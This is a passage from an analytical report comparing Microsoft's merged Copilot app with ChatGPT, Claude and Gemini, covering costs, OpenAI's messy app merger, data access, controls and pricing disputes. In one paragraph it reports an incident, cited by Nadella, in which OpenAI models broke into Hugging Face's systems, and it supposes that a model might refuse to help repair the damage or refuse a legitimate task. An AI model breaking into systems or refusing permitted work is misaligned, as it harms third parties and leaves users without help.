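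Even HMRC's cautious estimate is far above these thresholds. Sixty minutes a week is 240 minutes over four weeks, worth $160 at $40 an hour. But the formula counts every saved minute as a minute of useful work for the employer. If only a quarter of the saved time leads to anything useful, an employee has to save 126 minutes a month to pay for a $21 seat, or 294 minutes if the seat and a weekly Cowork task cost $49. HMRC's 240 minutes would then pay for the seat but not for the Cowork task as well, unless Cowork saved additional time.

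Unused seats raise the threshold further. If half of the 40 account managers never open Copilot, the other half each have to save twice as much to cover the cost of all 40 seats. The company should ask those who don't use it why. HMRC asked its non-users, and 46% named security and data privacy. Clear rules might settle that concern more cheaply than another round of general training.

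## Choosing between the combined app, separate tools and rivals

Even if Copilot saves enough time to pay for itself, a rival might save more, or staff might work better with separate tools. Supporters of a single app argue that its parts can share information about a job, that users spend less time moving work between tools, and that IT has only one set of controls to learn. Critics worry about crowded screens, lost features and dependence on one supplier, whose faults and price rises would affect all the tools at once.

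OpenAI released a combined app on 9 July 2026, four months before Home became generally available, so its users have had longer to find out whether these arguments hold.

### OpenAI's combined app

Before July, OpenAI had separate desktop apps for ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the browser Atlas. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, complained in a memo that "fragmentation has been slowing us down", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. Her complaint was about building the products, so it doesn't show that users wanted them combined.

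OpenAI's new desktop app combined ChatGPT and Codex and added Work, an agent for multi-step office tasks that resembles Cowork. In *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, OpenAI promised that users could start a task on a phone and continue it on the web, and that the desktop version could also use files on their computer. Within days, OpenAI withdrew its Atlas browser, ten months after releasing it (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). The new app has a built-in browser.

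Many people who opened ChatGPT couldn't find the chat because the app started in Work and had moved ordinary conversations into the sidebar, as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again*. Work conversations from the web or a phone did not appear on the desktop, according to the OpenAI help page that Gruber (2026) quoted two days after the launch.

*ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) collected reactions from that week. The analyst Benedict Evans asked, "What is the difference between a project, a task and a chat?" A programmer resented that an update had turned his Codex app into ChatGPT. Gruber ran the installer and found his old app in the Trash, although OpenAI had said it might remain as "ChatGPT Classic". Most of these critics are Mac developers or technology writers, who notice things other people don't, such as an app's memory use, but anyone would notice a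 missing chat history.

OpenAI fixed the worst problems in about a week. The app then opened in Chat, with Work in a tab beside it, and conversations synced between devices. *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports the same fixes. Siegler found the app usable again but still bloated, and thought OpenAI had rushed it out while copying Claude's desktop app.

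Later in July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Joanna Stern, "It's kind of a mess. We agree." He had hoped to launch without any tabs and expected the Work tab to disappear by the end of the year, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’*. He also said Codex had grown from 5 million to 10 million users in a few days, and largely agreed with Stern's suggestion that this was because OpenAI had put Codex inside ChatGPT. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many people came across Codex than of how many found it useful.

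In early November, OpenAI began testing a version of ChatGPT that merges Chat and Work and lets the AI decide which functions a request needs. Erard (2026), in *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave*, reports that only a small number of desktop users had it at first and that Codex will stay separate. People who prefer the old app, ChatGPT Classic, can use it until OpenAI retires it on 30 January 2027, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026).

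#### What this implies for Copilot

Microsoft avoided OpenAI's two worst mistakes by keeping chat on the first screen and not turning GitHub Copilot into an office app. It also released its app more slowly, so most users saw the new name in August and got the new functions months later. OpenAI's troubles are therefore poor evidence that Copilot users will object strongly.

Microsoft and OpenAI both had to decide whether the user or the software chooses between a quick answer and a long task. OpenAI wants its software to choose. In Copilot's Home, the user still chooses with a toggle, although Copilot may recommend Cowork. The toggle looks old-fashioned beside OpenAI's plan, but because Cowork uses credits, it helps users see when they are about to start spending them.

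Anthropic has a similar arrangement. In September it merged Claude's chat window with its Cowork agent and left Claude Code separate, Erard reports. All three companies are joining chat to office tasks while keeping a separate product for professional programmers. This suggests it is useful to ask which tools to combine, since none of the three has found a good way to combine everything.

### Testing the case for one app

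Shared context is the best reason to combine Chat and Cowork. When the account manager moves her customer briefing from one to the other, she doesn't have to explain it again. But OpenAI's launch showed that two tools can be in the same app without sharing conversations. Separate tools can also share much of the context if both can open the same SharePoint folder. A buyer can test how much carries over by starting a job on a phone, continuing it on a laptop and checking what is missing.

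With Office in Copilot, users don't have to export their slides to PowerPoint, because Copilot creates them as a PowerPoint file in OneDrive. In ChatGPT, users can create slides with colleagues in Space, its area for shared work, and then export them to PowerPoint, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. If the account manager exports a deck on Tuesday and a colleague changes the original on Wednesday, she has to reconcile the two versions, a small nuisance that grows if her team makes several presentations a week.

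The argument about controls is strongest for a company that already manages its staff's accounts and files with Microsoft's tools. Zac Paulson, of the Microsoft reseller ABM Technology Group, told CRN in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* that it is "emotionally taxing" to go to 27 different places for IT products. He earns money from selling Microsoft's products, but administrators who don't would probably agree. The benefit is incomplete for now, because many agent controls are still in preview and different kinds of agents can use different permissions.

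### Testing the case against

Users lost some features in both mergers. Microsoft withdrew Podcasts and Group Chat from the consumer app, and OpenAI withdrew Atlas. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that customers build, and directs companies to migration instructions in its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. Companies discontinue separate products too, so the mergers may not have caused all these losses, but a customer with everything in one app has fewer alternatives when a feature disappears.

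The Next Web's warning that one flaw could do more damage in a combined app is plausible but untested, since the four known Copilot incidents, described earlier, all came before the merger. The danger depends less on how many functions an app combines than on what each agent can read and whom it can contact. A company that gives Autopilot access to every mailbox takes that risk whether or not Autopilot has its own app.

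Shared limits are already a practical problem. OpenAI counts Work and Codex use against the same allowance, and Erard warns that heavy use of the merged Chat and Work could leave programmers with less for Codex. Copilot's monthly credit limit can have a similar effect because Cowork, Code and Autopilot all draw on it. With separate subscriptions, a large spreadsheet job in one tool can't stop a programmer from working in another, but the company pays for both.

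### How Copilot compares with its rivals

ChatGPT is the easiest rival to compare with Copilot because it now has a counterpart to nearly every part of the app. The ChatGPT entries below come mainly from the release notes and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, as they stood at the end of October.

| | Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace data | Microsoft 365 emails, files, meetings and chats, selected by Work IQ (November 2026) | Services the user or company connects (October 2026) |
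| Models | OpenAI and Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI only (October 2026) |
| Coding | Code, for people who don't program, in preview (December 2026); GitHub Copilot is separate | Codex, for programmers, as a separate view in the desktop app (October 2026) |
| Long-running agent | Autopilot, for Frontier customers (November 2026) | Dots, for some Pro and Business Premium users, with an Enterprise beta (September 2026) |
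| Administrator controls | Agent 365, Entra and Purview, partly in preview (November 2026) | Separate permissions for cloud tasks, local tasks and local coding (October 2026) |
| Price | $21 or $30 per user a month (July 2026), plus credits | Pro plans for individuals at $100, $200 or $500 a month, with credits for extra use (October 2026) |

The prices in the table are for different kinds of customer, so they don't show which product is cheaper for a company. Both suppliers charge a subscription plus extra for heavy use. A firm can compare them by getting a quote from OpenAI for Business seats, then running the same ten tasks in each product and adding the cost of the credits.

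Many companies will choose based on access to workplace data. ChatGPT works with the apps that a user or company connects to it, and those connections keep their existing data permissions, according to OpenAI. A company should first check that these connections reach the systems where it keeps its files. OpenAI lists new Gmail messages, new messages in a Slack channel and activity on GitHub as events that can start a task in ChatGPT Work without a new request. A company that uses Outlook and Teams should check whether events in those apps can also start tasks before it plans any automatic work around them.

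OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September, four days after Microsoft presented Autopilot. A dot is an always-on agent with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do alone. At launch, OpenAI did not offer dots to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and they were off by default for companies on Enterprise plans. Since late October, some American Pro users have been able to text their dots. Individuals could buy access to a dot while Autopilot was still in private preview, but this earlier availability doesn't make a dot safer to trust with ten weeks of reminders for an annual report.

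The two companies' controls also differ in scope. A ChatGPT administrator can let an employee run Work on her own computer while blocking cloud tasks, or allow Work but not Codex. These permissions are clear and useful, but they apply only to OpenAI's product. Microsoft wants Agent 365 to cover other companies' agents too, which matters more as a company uses more of them.

Claude is the rival most closely related to Microsoft's Cowork, which drew on technology from Anthropic's agent of the same name. Since October 2025 Anthropic has offered companies a connector that lets Claude search SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams. A company with Copilot can already choose Claude models in Cowork, so the obvious reason to buy Claude as well is Claude Code rather than a preference for how the model writes.

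Google has the same advantage with its own customers that Microsoft has with Microsoft 365 companies. It builds Gemini into Gmail, Docs and Meet, and in January 2025 it began including Gemini in its business subscriptions instead of selling it as an extra. In October 2025 Google also launched Gemini Enterprise, which can search Microsoft 365 as well as Google's own services. It costs $21 or $30 per user a month depending on the edition, the same prices as Copilot. A company that keeps its mail and documents with Google has little reason to move them just to use Copilot.

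Copilot offers several of the AI models its rivals use, so model benchmarks aren't enough to choose between the products. The products differ in which documents the model receives, what it can do with them and how easily a person can check the result. The account manager could compare them better by giving each one the same request for her briefing and the same access, then having a colleague compare the errors without knowing which product wrote which version.

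### Microsoft as supplier, investor and competitor

When the account manager chooses a Claude model in Cowork, Microsoft is selling her a model that Anthropic would like to sell her directly. The same is true of OpenAI's models. Microsoft has invested in both companies, and it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026, CRN reported.

Microsoft also earns money from Copilot's rivals as cloud customers. Its cloud revenue passed $214 billion in the year to June. Nearly 90% came from customers other than the companies that make the most advanced models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and similar firms accounted for over $21 billion. Microsoft therefore gains something when a rival to Copilot succeeds, though it would much rather keep the office customer.

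Nadella's answer to this position is to make models interchangeable. On the July call, he said Microsoft separates a company's context and memory, and the software that lets a model act, from any one model, so that "every model is substitutable". To show the danger of relying on one model, he cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. He argued that a company might need another model to repair the damage, especially if the first one refused to help.

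The choice of models is an advantage over ChatGPT and Claude, which mainly offer their makers' own models. If one model becomes expensive or refuses a legitimate task, the user can pick another from a menu. The arrangement depends on two competitors continuing to supply their best models, which they were still doing in November.

Microsoft is also developing its own models as replacements. Nadella said its MAI-Code-1-Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks at lower cost, but that is Microsoft's own comparison and is limited to those tasks. If Auto sends more work to Microsoft's models, customers will have more reason to ask how it balances quality and cost.

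Because the models are interchangeable, a customer depends less on OpenAI and Anthropic and more on Microsoft. A team that left Copilot could still open its Word and Excel files elsewhere, but it would have more trouble moving the information saved in its Workspaces, the skills its staff have written and the programs it hosts on Managed Runtime. Keeping important instructions and decisions in ordinary documents can reduce this problem.

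### Disputes over how Microsoft sells Copilot

Two consumer regulators have challenged the way Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company to court. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers to its Personal and Family plans. Microsoft told them they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, but according to the ACCC it did not mention a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot.

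In TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans*, ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said subscribers could have kept their existing features at the lower price. The price of the Family plan had gone up by 29%, and that of the Personal plan by more. The ACCC objects to the missing information about the cheaper option, not to the price rise itself, and wants penalties for Microsoft and compensation for customers. Microsoft first replied that "consumer trust and transparency are top priorities". In November 2025 it apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to the Copilot-free Classic plans.

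The court does not appear to have ruled on the ACCC's case. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, November 2026) describes a separate claim, which one man brought about three emails.

The British Competition and Markets Authority is investigating a similar complaint, that Microsoft misled customers when it raised prices and obscured the cheaper Classic plan, but it has not found that Microsoft broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reported the investigation in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* on 29 July, the day Nadella confirmed the super app.

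Both cases are about household subscriptions, so they don't decide whether Microsoft sells Copilot fairly to companies. They do support the worry that a supplier can use a bundle to raise the price of something customers already need, because Microsoft added an AI assistant to the subscriptions of millions of people who wanted only Word and Excel, and charged them more.

### Three typical users

#### A company that uses Microsoft 365

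A company should try Copilot first if its important information is already in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint. The company can use its existing accounts and permissions, and staff can work on the same files as their colleagues. The strongest reason to choose another product is that staff do much of their work in other systems, such as Slack or a sales database that Copilot can't reach.

The company can choose different products for different groups. It could buy Copilot for the account managers, leave occasional users on Copilot Chat and pay for Codex or Claude Code for its programmers. Each additional supplier adds a contract and a set of permissions to review, so a second tool should do something that Copilot can't do well. The company should base the decision on the parts it can use today, so it could join a trial of Autopilot but shouldn't buy a thousand seats for it yet.

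#### A programmer

The combined app matters least to programmers, whose realistic choice is between GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Code. GitHub Copilot suits a team that already reviews code changes on GitHub and wants models from several companies. Codex can also review pull requests on GitHub, and its cloud version keeps working while the programmer's laptop is asleep.

The programmer can best compare the tools on her own code. She could take five bugs that the team has already fixed, give each tool the code from before the fix, and measure how long she needs to review and correct the result. She should also check what else uses the allowance, because making long reports in ChatGPT Work may leave her with less for Codex at the end of the week.

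#### A private person

Someone who already pays for Microsoft 365 should try the Copilot functions in that subscription before buying another, particularly if they work mostly in Word or Excel. Someone who mainly wants conversation, voice or help with everyday life may prefer ChatGPT, which OpenAI has been extending with flashcards, shopping and, in the United States, personal finance. Another option is Meta's Muse, which Herrera describes as a personal agent for things like food orders and bank statements. Free versions make these apps easy to compare, preferably before connecting a bank account or a mailbox.

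An always-on agent is still expensive to try at home, since the cheapest ChatGPT plan for individuals that includes a dot costs $100 a month. Microsoft 365 subscribers who never use Copilot could save money by switching to the Classic plan before their next renewal, where Microsoft still offers it.
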